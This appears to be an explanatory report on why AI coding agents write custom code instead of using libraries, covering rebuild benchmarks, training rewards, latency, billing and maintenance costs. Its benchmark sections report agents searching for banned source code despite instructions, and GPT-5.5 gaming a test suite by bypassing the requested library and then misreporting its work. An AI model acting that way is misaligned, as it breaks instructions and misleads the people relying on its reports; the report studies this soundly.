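Many coding benchmarks give agents little opportunity to adopt a library. In SWE-bench, one of the best known, agents fix reported problems in existing projects, and the correct fix often changes only a few lines. In several newer benchmarks, the agent must rebuild a whole existing program or library.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed the coding test MirrorCode with the evaluation group METR. An agent must write a new program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one. It can run the existing program and read its documentation but can't see its source code. The 25 programs include interpreters and tools for compression and cryptography. Epoch AI's public ranking uses 15 of them and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

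ProgramBench has the same basic design. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents build whole libraries from a written specification for each feature.

| Benchmark | What the agent rebuilds | What it works from | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | 25 command-line programs | The running program, its documentation and sample tests | Off |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs, including FFmpeg and SQLite | The running program and its documentation | Off |
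| NL2Repo-Pro | 150 libraries with a median of 74,000 lines | An overview and feature specifications | Off |

Cutting off the internet hides the original source code and, according to Epoch AI, also stops agents from using third-party dependencies. ProgramBench's original programs rely on a median of ten libraries each, and one relies on 113. Yang and colleagues give the agent a container with several programming languages and standard build tools, but they install nothing specific to the task. To reproduce a program that uses ten libraries, an agent has to rewrite the parts of them that the program needs, unless a language's standard library covers those parts.

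A benchmark can keep agents from copying the original project while still letting them use other libraries. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the predecessor of NL2Repo-Pro, asks agents to build Python libraries from a single document and grades them only with the original projects' tests. *E2E-SWE* (2026) ran 13 models on its 104 tasks with the internet switched off so that agents couldn't download the public originals. It installed the required dependencies first, so agents could still call the libraries that the human authors used.

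Published scores on NL2Repo-Bench also vary with how they are counted. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8, while *E2E-SWE* reports 22.1% and 7.7%. The higher numbers are probably average pass rates and the lower ones the share of libraries that passed every test, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure (45.1) but higher on the second (12.5%), so a developer choosing between them would pick a different model depending on the measure. Neither measure rewards using existing code. Qi and colleagues warn that a pass rate can overstate how much of a library works.

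### Why looking up the answer is cheating

These benchmarks are meant to test whether an agent can design and write a large program. If the program's source code is public, an agent with internet access can download and submit it, which reveals almost nothing about that ability. In early trials, Yang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 identify a program from its help text as tui-journal, a diary tool, and copy the code from GitHub.

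They first tried allowing internet access while forbidding cheating. They told agents not to search the internet or package registries for the project's source code, even if they recognised the program, and threatened to post offenders' records on an "online wall of shame". Nine AI judges then read the record of each attempt, and an attempt was flagged if at least five found a violation.

The judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT-5 mini's. For the first three models, 79% to 95% of the flagged attempts involved looking up source code. Some agents bypassed the ban on copying from GitHub by installing the project as a dependency and reading the downloaded files.

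The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of ordinary libraries already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, and four said it was legitimate because the libraries were not the program under test. In another task, the model read a published package's documentation on a public website. Four judges called this cheating and five did not, so the attempt counted. In everyday programming, both would be sensible ways to research existing work. Yang and colleagues stopped trying to separate cheating from legitimate research and turned off internet access.

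That is a sound decision for a benchmark, but a model trained on thousands of tasks where looking for existing code is impossible or forbidden may search less in general. Or it may learn only to avoid searching when the instructions forbid it.

The cheating rates are evidence against a general aversion to searching, since these models looked for existing code even after being told not to. The wiki case may differ because the agents in ProgramBench knew that the program they had to write already existed, and its help text often included its name. A request to fix typos on a wiki doesn't mention any existing program, so Claude would have had to realise that one probably existed.

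### Does training use these tasks?

At least one academic project, *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to rebuild programs. It turned public repositories into 1,648 sealed training environments. For each one, an agent prepares the dependencies online and then has to compile the original program offline. Other agents write tests by comparing results with the original. The tests must pass on the original program, give the same result every time and fail on a dummy program.

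The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on records of attempts in these environments, without using reinforcement learning. The average share of ProgramBench tests that the model passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%. With a harness that separates analysis, writing and review, the original model reached 55.71% and the fine-tuned one 56.25%, so most of the benefit of training disappeared once the model had better working instructions. These scores show that practice at rebuilding programs can make a model better at it, but they don't measure whether the model became less likely to import a library when it had the choice.

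*ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks from the company Vetto, recommends this kind of task for reinforcement learning. When a program has hundreds of tests, a model earns partial credit for each feature that works, so it gets useful feedback long before it completes the task. Importing a library gives no such gradual feedback, but if the environment provided libraries, an agent could use them for some features and earn the same partial credit.

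Rebuilding tasks do reward research into how the original program behaves. Vetto notes that the four leading agents analysed in the ProgramBench study spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to observe it. Training on such tasks may make a model better at this kind of investigation, but it gives the model no practice at finding a library that would save it the work.

None of these projects shows how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train their coding models. The companies would have to disclose whether a model can reach a package registry during training and whether its score includes anything besides test results. Training can also draw on users' reactions, which may reward different behaviour. The rise in custom code among newer Anthropic models is consistent with both training in sealed environments and Amplifying's explanation that newer models build more because they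 can.

### Passing 222 tests without the library

Yanuo Ma and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of the gap between a test score and the requested work. They asked GitHub Copilot's agent to write a data table library, but it often built the table's features into a demonstration page instead. In the runs with access to the 222 tests, the agent could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The tests didn't conflict with the request, because a correct library would have passed all of them.

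Access to the tests raised the scores. The six runs without them scored between 148 and 189, while 11 of the 12 runs with them scored 221 or 222. Those 11 included all seven runs that bypassed the library (five of GPT-5.5's six runs with the tests and two of Claude Opus 4.7's six).

The test scores did not reflect whether the demonstration page used the library properly. Claude scored 222 in all six runs, although the page used the library properly in four and bypassed parts of it in two. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column resizing in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of that feature still passed. In a Claude run that used its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

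The agent's own reports were no more reliable. At the end of one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing and that 222 tests had passed. In fact, it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library, and it scored 221 in the final check.

The instructions don't explain this, because in every run they called for reusable building blocks and ruled out a monolithic demonstration. Half of the runs with tests also included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that warning, Claude built and used a real library in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in two of three.

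Even when Claude kept the library, it dropped work that the tests didn't check. Without access to the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run and included the file needed to publish the library. With access, it did neither in any of the six runs.

This experiment used one task, one harness and two models, and it varied what the agents could check while they worked, not how they were trained. Ma and colleagues raise training on test results as a possible cause but say their study can't settle it. The agents may just have chosen the easiest way to get a passing result, since putting sorting directly into the page avoids designing a library and connecting it to the page.

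In the third GPT-5.5 run with the warning, the agent opened the testing tool's help page once and never ran the tests. It built a working library, reviewed it and stopped. Its score of 161 was the lowest of the 12 runs. If training had used those tests as the reward, the five GPT-5.5 runs that bypassed the library or never wrote one would have earned a higher reward than this one.

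## How do users' wish for speed and providers' revenue affect research?

People who use coding agents see the finished code at once but maintain it much later, so they may prefer an agent that starts writing immediately to one that first spends two minutes looking for a library. Companies can act on that preference, or on their own costs, when they train a model and choose its settings. Researchers have measured how waiting affects users, but mostly with delays of a few seconds, and none of their experiments had an agent use the extra time to look for existing code.

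### Seconds of delay

Copilot Arena is an editor extension that shows developers two code completions from different models and lets them accept either or neither. The paper *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer developers waited, the less likely they were to accept either one. These waits were short, with a median of 1.61 seconds before a new way of pairing models cut it to 1.07.

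Delay affected whether the developers took a suggestion at all, but not which one they thought was better. The extension holds back both completions until the slower one is ready. LMArena's *Copilot Arena* describes an early ranking from autumn 2024 in which the two top-rated models were also the two slowest.

Data from a large technology company seem to point the other way. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers. Developers with longer average waits tended to accept suggestions more often. But the wait for each individual suggestion made no significant difference, so the pattern may reflect differences between developers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models write better code when they take longer. However, these developers also received longer suggestions on average,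 and longer code takes more time to write, which may explain the longer waits instead.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month study in which deliberately delaying code suggestions raised their acceptance rate from 4.9% to 18.6%. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes such a system, which waits longer when a developer has recently accepted few suggestions. The delay keeps suggestions from arriving just as the developer starts typing again. But those developers hadn't asked for the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence of how long people will wait for an answer they requested.

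Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested that more directly in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026). They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as slightly less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11), although the same model wrote them all. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had changed their prompting because of the delay, for example by putting more into each prompt. None of the tasks involved programming, and the participants had no faster chatbot to switch to.

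### When a faster answer is available

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, let developers compare two models on the same request in its editor, Windsurf. Users could vote for the first to finish without waiting for the other. After 40,000 votes in a week, Cognition summed up the result in its *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* as "the people want speed". Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 did better on low effort than on medium. Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, also did well, so the company had a commercial reason to like the result.

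Fast models did less well in the final ranking of Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), which closed on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 took the top three places, while two models built for speed, GPT-5.3-Codex Spark and Grok Code Fast 1, came last. Opus 4.6 finished 187 points ahead of Grok Code Fast 1, which by the usual formula for such ratings means that users would choose it about 75% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash still ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference was within the margin of error.

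Users seem to choose the faster of two answers when both are about equally good, but to wait for one that is clearly better. This is only mildly encouraging for the search for existing code, because people vote soon after they see the result, when a program that rebuilds a library can look just as good as one that imports it.

Usage logs show what people do when nobody asks them to compare models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so if the 17% holds for both groups, this kind of impatience ended roughly 1% of turns. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

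The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which used sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, found a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code. A minute of searching would more than double either figure. But the longest 0.1% of turns in Anthropic's data lasted over 45 minutes, and a minute would add only about 2% to one of those, which someone who had left the agent to work alone would hardly notice.

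Many people stop watching well before that. Participants in *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) described switching to another tab or reading a paper while a model wrote code, and some recognised that this hurt their concentration. Once they have switched, another minute of research may matter little to them. Research before a quick edit is more of a nuisance and can save less work.

A deadline can rule out a search for existing code before an agent starts work. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes a need to analyse programs written in a specialised language when it was "already too late to dive into existing tools". The agents, running on models from late 2025, also seemed to rush. Claude Code looked for the smallest patch that would "close the issue", and 2,000 lines of Python that mostly duplicated other code could pile up. Codex kept announcing that it was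 "running out of time" when it had plenty of room left in its context window. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a user's haste and an agent's shortcuts can together limit the search for existing code.

### Default effort and instructions to be brief

Companies can shorten the wait by lowering a model's default reasoning setting, also called its effort. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because "users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The company made another small cut in February.

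Cost can also favor faster answers. OpenAI built a router that sent harder ChatGPT questions to slower reasoning models, then removed it for users on its free and cheapest plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because those models can take minutes to answer. The router also raised OpenAI's costs. OpenAI cited user feedback for the removal. When a change both pleases impatient users and saves money, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Both cases concern ordinary chat, not coding agents.

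Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 are a closer match. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline that users had noticed to three changes:

| Date | Change | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits, fewer users reaching their usage limits | Reversed on 7 April after complaints |
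| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it on every later turn; fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in final replies | Less verbose output | Reversed on 20 April |

In Anthropic's tests before the first change, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people left it on medium. The users who complained said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Most others may have been satisfied or may have ignored the notices, but either way the default determined how long the model reasoned for most users.

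The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system instructions one at a time. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic's published results don't measure whether Claude searched less or rebuilt more libraries during those weeks. Lower effort could plausibly have that effect, since GPT-5.6 Luna read far fewer library files at its lowest reasoning setting than at its highest. A 25-word limit on text between tool calls leaves little room to compare two libraries there, though a model can still compare them in its hidden reasoning. A 100-word limit on replies also gives the agent a reason not to mention a library it considered and rejected.

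An instruction to avoid new libraries would affect reuse much more directly. Anthropic mentions no such instruction in its account, but users can add one to a context file. Agents would probably follow it, since Xu and Wu found that instructions in these files usually override the example of existing code.

### Training on users' reactions

Users' preferences can also change the model itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains some of its models on how customers respond to them. The first was Tab, its autocomplete model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when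 p is above 25%.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so training on acceptance doesn't always lead to more code. But the model learned only whether users wanted the code at that moment.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a version to customers, turning their reactions into rewards, and producing an updated version about five hours later. In tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction, and delays fell by 10.3%.

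These measures would barely distinguish a library call from a working copy of the library. Both would stay in the codebase, and a user who didn't know the library existed wouldn't complain about either. Most feedback also arrives within an hour of an edit, whereas Claude's 3,000 lines in the wiki case built up over a day, and the work of maintaining them would come later still. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and receive feedback less often, but on complete results. That could help if the reviewer checks for existing alternatives.

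Rewards of this kind can also change how a model prepares for a task. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A model could learn to search for libraries less in the same way, and a company would probably notice only if it tracked how often the model searched.

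Cursor also charges the model for effort during training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it adds a penalty to the reward so that the model will be quick on easy requests and think for longer on hard ones:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens the model uses for thinking, tool calls, tool output and its final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. Reading a library's documentation adds to x, but so does writing code, because the agent writes files through tool calls.

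The penalty rises more slowly as x grows, so the same search costs more on a small job than on a large one. As an illustration, take k = 1 and q = 0.5, and suppose that a search uses 5 units of effort. Writing a small job by hand takes 3 units, or 1 with a library. Writing a large job by hand takes 99 units, or 19 with a library. The penalties are:

| | Write it by hand | Search and use a library | Search, find nothing, write it by hand |
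|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Large job | 18.0 | 8.0 | 18.5 |

With these numbers, a search never saves effort on the small job. On the large one, it saves effort on average if the chance of finding a usable library is above about 5%. A penalty on effort can therefore encourage research, as long as the training tasks include large jobs that a library would shorten and the model can reach the library. On tasks like those in LibraryDesignBench, where reading about the library used more tokens than the library saved, the same penalty would encourage writing the code by hand.

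Cursor also reports that the reward reflects whether code is concise and follows good engineering principles, which could favour a short library call. Composer can search the web, and Cursor trains it with tools equivalent to those it uses in deployment. This differs from the sealed, tests-only environments of academic projects, which are therefore a poor guide to how every company trains its models.

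### Who gains from a longer session?

A provider's income depends on how it charges. In the earlier example at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the user pays $1.20 if the agent writes all 3,000 lines itself, or 31 cents if it finds a library and writes only 200 lines.

| How the company earns money | 20-line function | 3,000-line job |
|---|---|---|
| Charges per token | Research brings in 23 cents more | Skipping research brings in 89 cents more |
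| Charges a flat subscription and runs its own model | Research raises its costs | Research lowers its costs |
| Charges a flat fee and buys tokens from others | Research raises its bill | Research lowers its bill |

Under **billing per token**, providers earn more from long sessions, whatever the agent does in them. They earn more when an agent writes long custom code, and may do so again whenever an agent has to reread it. But reading documentation also uses tokens, so on tasks like those in LibraryDesignBench a provider would earn more when agents used an established library. Providers also earn from code that people throw away. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in users' commits, the changes they saved to the project.

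Customers who pay per token, unlike providers, benefit when agents use fewer tokens. The developer at jedi.be suggests that token costs may eventually bring reuse back, because reimplementing everything wastes tokens. The developer also suggests that library descriptions written for language models could help.

**A flat subscription** brings in the same revenue however long the agent works, so each extra token costs the provider money. Usage limits cap that cost and give users some reason to save tokens too. Anthropic said one reason it lowered Claude Code's default effort was to make users' limits last longer. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Codex users a smaller model once they had used 90% of their five-hour allowance. A provider selling such a plan would want quick answers to small requests, but it would also gain if the agent imported a library instead of writing 3,000 lines.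 However, the provider may also benefit when users keep reaching their limits, since they may buy a more expensive plan.

**A harness maker** that buys tokens from a model provider has a similar reason to keep sessions short if it charges its own customers a flat fee. If it adds a markup to each token, it earns more from longer sessions. It can also use its own model instead of buying tokens. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that running Composer costs less than what other companies charge for leading models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per task for the later Composer 2.5 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. This compares a fast setting with a very thorough one, so it exaggerates the saving for ordinary use. A harness maker with a cheap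 model of its own can afford more research per task, but it may prefer to keep the saving or make its agent faster.

Although these incentives exist, no published account from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor cited here shows a company discouraging research to make more money. The companies attribute their changes to delay, usage limits and users' preferences, and Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. A company would be unlikely to announce such a policy, so the lack of such an account proves little. But the incentives don't all favour custom code, and whether revenue could explain the habit depends on the billing model and the size of the job.

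### Counting the code that AI writes

AI companies and their customers often use the share of code written by AI as a sign of progress. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed lines. This share is a fair measure of how much people rely on agents to write code, but making it a target would reward custom code. Suppose people have written 7,000 lines of a project. An agent that adds 3,000 lines of custom code has written 30% of the project, while one that does the same job in 200 lines with a library has written under 3%.

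The count also misses useful work that produces no code. In 25% of the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as understanding the project or finding bugs. If an agent spent a session finding the right library and the user then added it by hand, the agent's work would add nothing to the count.

Dividing cost by lines of code would still mislead anyone comparing custom code with a library. In the Astra example, the custom version costs almost four times as much in total as the library version, but only 4 cents per 100 lines compared with 15.5 cents, because it has many more lines. Cost per committed line does help show how much effort goes into code that people keep. Baumann and colleagues report a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with $0.92 when people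 and agents shared the writing.

Little evidence suggests that such publicity affects how companies train their models. It is more likely to matter inside a customer's company, if managers set targets for AI-written code and developers stop asking whether the code is necessary.

### Do customers leave?

One counterargument is that providers need to keep their customers. If an agent produces code that nobody can maintain, its users will eventually switch to a better agent, and the provider will lose far more revenue than it gained from a few extra tokens. Cursor similarly argues that, in training, real users are less forgiving than a simulated test.

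The Claude Code case offers some support. LeadDev described a backlash from users, and Anthropic restored high effort about five weeks after lowering it. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits. But the complaints don't show that users cancelled, and Anthropic didn't say in its account whether it lost customers.

Those users were also reacting to something they could see within days. A rebuilt library may work for months before it fails on an unusual input or needs a security fix. By then someone else may be maintaining the project, and they may never connect the problem with the agent's decision not to search. Some customers won't mind the extra code. The jedi.be developer finds maintenance more manageable now that AI can help to understand and update code, and so has little reason to leave a tool because it writes more of it.

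Customers who object also need a better agent to switch to. Moving from Claude Code to Codex might not help much, since both agents often favoured custom code in Ong's comparison.

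## When does custom code cost more than a library?

Maintenance makes up about 70% of a program's total cost, according to an estimate by Boehm cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). That share may now be higher, because coding agents have made code much cheaper to write. A fair comparison between custom code and a library therefore has to include maintenance costs.

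### Adding up five years

Over T years, the two options cost:

- Custom code = W + T × (M + F)
- Library = A + T × (U + D)

For custom code, W is the cost of writing and checking it, M is the cost of a year's upkeep and F is the expected cost of a year's failures. For a library, A is the cost of finding it and connecting it to the program, U is the cost of a year's updates and D is the expected cost of a year's failures that come from the library. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019) explains how to calculate a figure like D by multiplying the cost of each bad outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

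This example uses two coding jobs and illustrative figures, including $50 an hour for a person's time. The first job is a parser for wiki markup, a complicated format with templates inside other templates. The second is a ten-line helper that puts a backslash before characters with a special meaning in search patterns.

| | Parser, custom | Parser, library | Helper, custom | Helper, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
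| Getting it working | $101 | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| Upkeep or updates per year | $300 | $50 | $2 | $10 |
| Expected failures per year | $100 | $40 | $1 | $40 |
| Total over five years | $2,101 | $500 | $20 | $255 |

An agent writes the custom parser for about a dollar, and a person spends two hours checking it. The parser then needs six hours of work a year as pages turn up with markup it can't handle. It also has a 20% chance each year of damaging pages in a way that takes ten hours to repair. The helper needs almost no attention after the first day. Cox says that escape-string-regexp, a real eight-line package that does the helper's job, may never need to change again.

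Each library has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $2,000 incident, so their expected cost of failure is the same. A malicious release can do as much damage from an eight-line package as from a large one. Unlike the helper library, the parser library saves enough work to justify that risk.

The result for the parser depends mostly on upkeep. For custom code to break even, AI would have to cut its upkeep and failure costs from $400 a year to about $80 without making the library any cheaper. If the user throws the program away after a day, the cost gap between custom code and the library shrinks to $51.

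A library that the project already uses differs from a new one because somebody already updates it and the project already bears its risk. In one task that Singla and colleagues propose, an agent has to fix how the project reads dates in a standard format. The project already has dateutil, a Python library with a function for this, so the agent should call that function.

### Can agents maintain what agents write?

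If agents can maintain their own code with little effort, M and F may be small. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten versions that passed the project's existing tests but didn't already solve the original task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from the human-written functions and once from its own.

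Across four models and four benchmarks, agents solved fewer tasks when starting from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. Some of the comparisons were very small (one benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared), and each model attempted each task once from each starting point. But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because in the 454 cases where the agent succeeded from only one of the two versions, it was the human version 64.3% of the time.

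Changes in how the first agent's code checked inputs or handled errors predicted these failures, but the code's complexity and length did not. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human's stopped with an error. An AI judge traced the later failure to a change of this kind in about a fifth of the cases it examined. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since the later tests came from the human project and an agent's code could fail them just for behaving differently.

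Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used longer sequences. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted every later task from the developers' code and also from the code they had left behind themselves. This table shows how often the new task's tests and all the earlier tasks' tests passed at the end:

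| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs of attempts | From developers' code | From agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

About two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents almost never fixed the failures. When those tests passed, the disadvantage disappeared. After Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code. That difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

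The two-thirds figure partly reflects unfinished work. Agents passed the first task's tests only about 43% of the time, and because they never saw the tests, they had no direct way to learn what they had got wrong. A team that ran such tests after every change would catch many of these failures before the next task.

CodeThread found a disadvantage even in code that passed its tests, while SWE-Maintain found none. The two results may be closer than they look, because SWE-Maintain's interval on the new task alone runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a small disadvantage is possible. Its changes were also short, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, which left little code that could be messy. CodeThread also used older models.

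Passing today's tests doesn't guarantee easy upkeep either. In one SWE-Maintain case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer's fix defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places the task used. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Then new code from the project's history relied on the definitions the agent had left out, and eight of the third task's ten tests failed.

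Neither experiment compared custom code with a library, but both suggest that upkeep depends heavily on tests. A mature library usually comes with tests and years of bug reports, while a custom parser has only the tests that somebody writes for it. The parser's owner also takes on a library maintainer's job, which involves taking a package through successive releases without breaking what already works. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, 2026) reports that agents still struggle with this.

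### Upkeep in working projects

Studies of real projects suggest that agent-written code needs about as much upkeep per line as human code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at an 11% higher rate than human lines, but the confidence interval runs from 15% lower to 45% higher. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days and reports no higher upkeep per line for any of five agents.

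Agents' code may need more bug fixes. Xia and Miller found that bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines after 180 days, compared with 2.7% of people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix, though the same agent made 69.6% of those fixes. But when Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design on other data, the bug-fix result depended on how they classified each commit's purpose.

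If each line takes roughly the same upkeep, longer code takes much more work to maintain. The owner of the 3,000 lines in the wiki case would have 15 times as much code to maintain as the owner of a 200-line script that uses libraries. The work might not be 15 times as great, since some code never needs attention, but there would be much more code to read and understand.

A sudden increase in code can have lasting side effects on a project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and total complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted.

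Much of that increase came from having more code. After allowing for each project's size and pace, He et al. attribute a 9% rise in complexity to Cursor. They estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines it later adds by about 65%. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, so they suspect that some developers stopped using it.

These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and today's agents are much better. Lines added are also a poor measure of speed, because rewriting a library would count as progress.

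He et al. estimate a 7% rise in the share of duplicated lines, which is not statistically significant. That fits the mixed results from earlier comparisons of agents and people.

Counts within one project also leave out code that a company rebuilds in several places. In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an agent build groups of related websites and research programs. When the agent also maintained a shared library for each group, the websites worked about as well and took significantly less code. Simpler versions of the method shortened the code in some ways but put more of its complexity into overcomplicated functions. A company can therefore reduce upkeep by sharing its own code if someone designs the shared part well.

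### Why programmers avoid dependencies

Cox argues that programmers adopt libraries too casually. A dependency is a stranger's code running inside their own program, and it often brings in code from other strangers. In March 2016, the developer of left-pad removed the package from npm. It contained one eight-line function, but popular projects such as React and Babel depended on it indirectly, and its removal broke most Node.js builds.

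Attackers use the same chains of trust. In 2018, developers discovered that event-stream, an npm package for processing data, contained hidden code that stole bitcoin from users of one wallet app. The code had been there for two and a half months. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes how a developer noticed in March 2024 that a login program was using too much processor time and traced the problem to a backdoor planted in the latest version of liblzma, a compression library. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages. Agents create another opening when they invent package names, which attackers can then register.

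Writing a ten-line helper by hand doesn't always avoid the risk of using the public package, because another library may install that package anyway. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes a program whose 20 direct dependencies bring in 161 indirect ones. In 2019, 30% of all npm packages depended directly or indirectly on the small package escape-string-regexp.

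Updating a library quickly fixes known flaws but can also bring in malicious code. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a library for building websites, two months after a corrected version came out. *YUL* presents a system that blocks an agent from declaring anything except a package's latest release. But the malicious code in event-stream and liblzma was in the latest version. A short delay for ordinary updates, with faster action on known flaws, would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

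Agents don't yet seem to reduce the effort this work takes. Singla and colleagues found that agents' dependency changes introduced 924 known vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. These results give no reason to lower U or D in the comparison, though they don't directly test skill.

Licences can also rule out a library. Cox notes that many projects on GitHub have no clear licence, and that Google forbids some licences as too onerous and others as too vague. When a programmer needs only a small part of a library, Cox suggests copying that part with its copyright notice. The programmer then has to fix any bugs in the copy, but nobody else can change or remove it.

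Custom code can be right even for a complex job. When Cox and a colleague began building Google's code search in 2006, they planned to use PCRE, a popular library for matching text patterns. They learned that it had a history of security flaws, and in one test it was 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. They replaced it piece by piece and eventually published their own library, RE2. But they had found and tested PCRE first, and they had the expertise to write something better.

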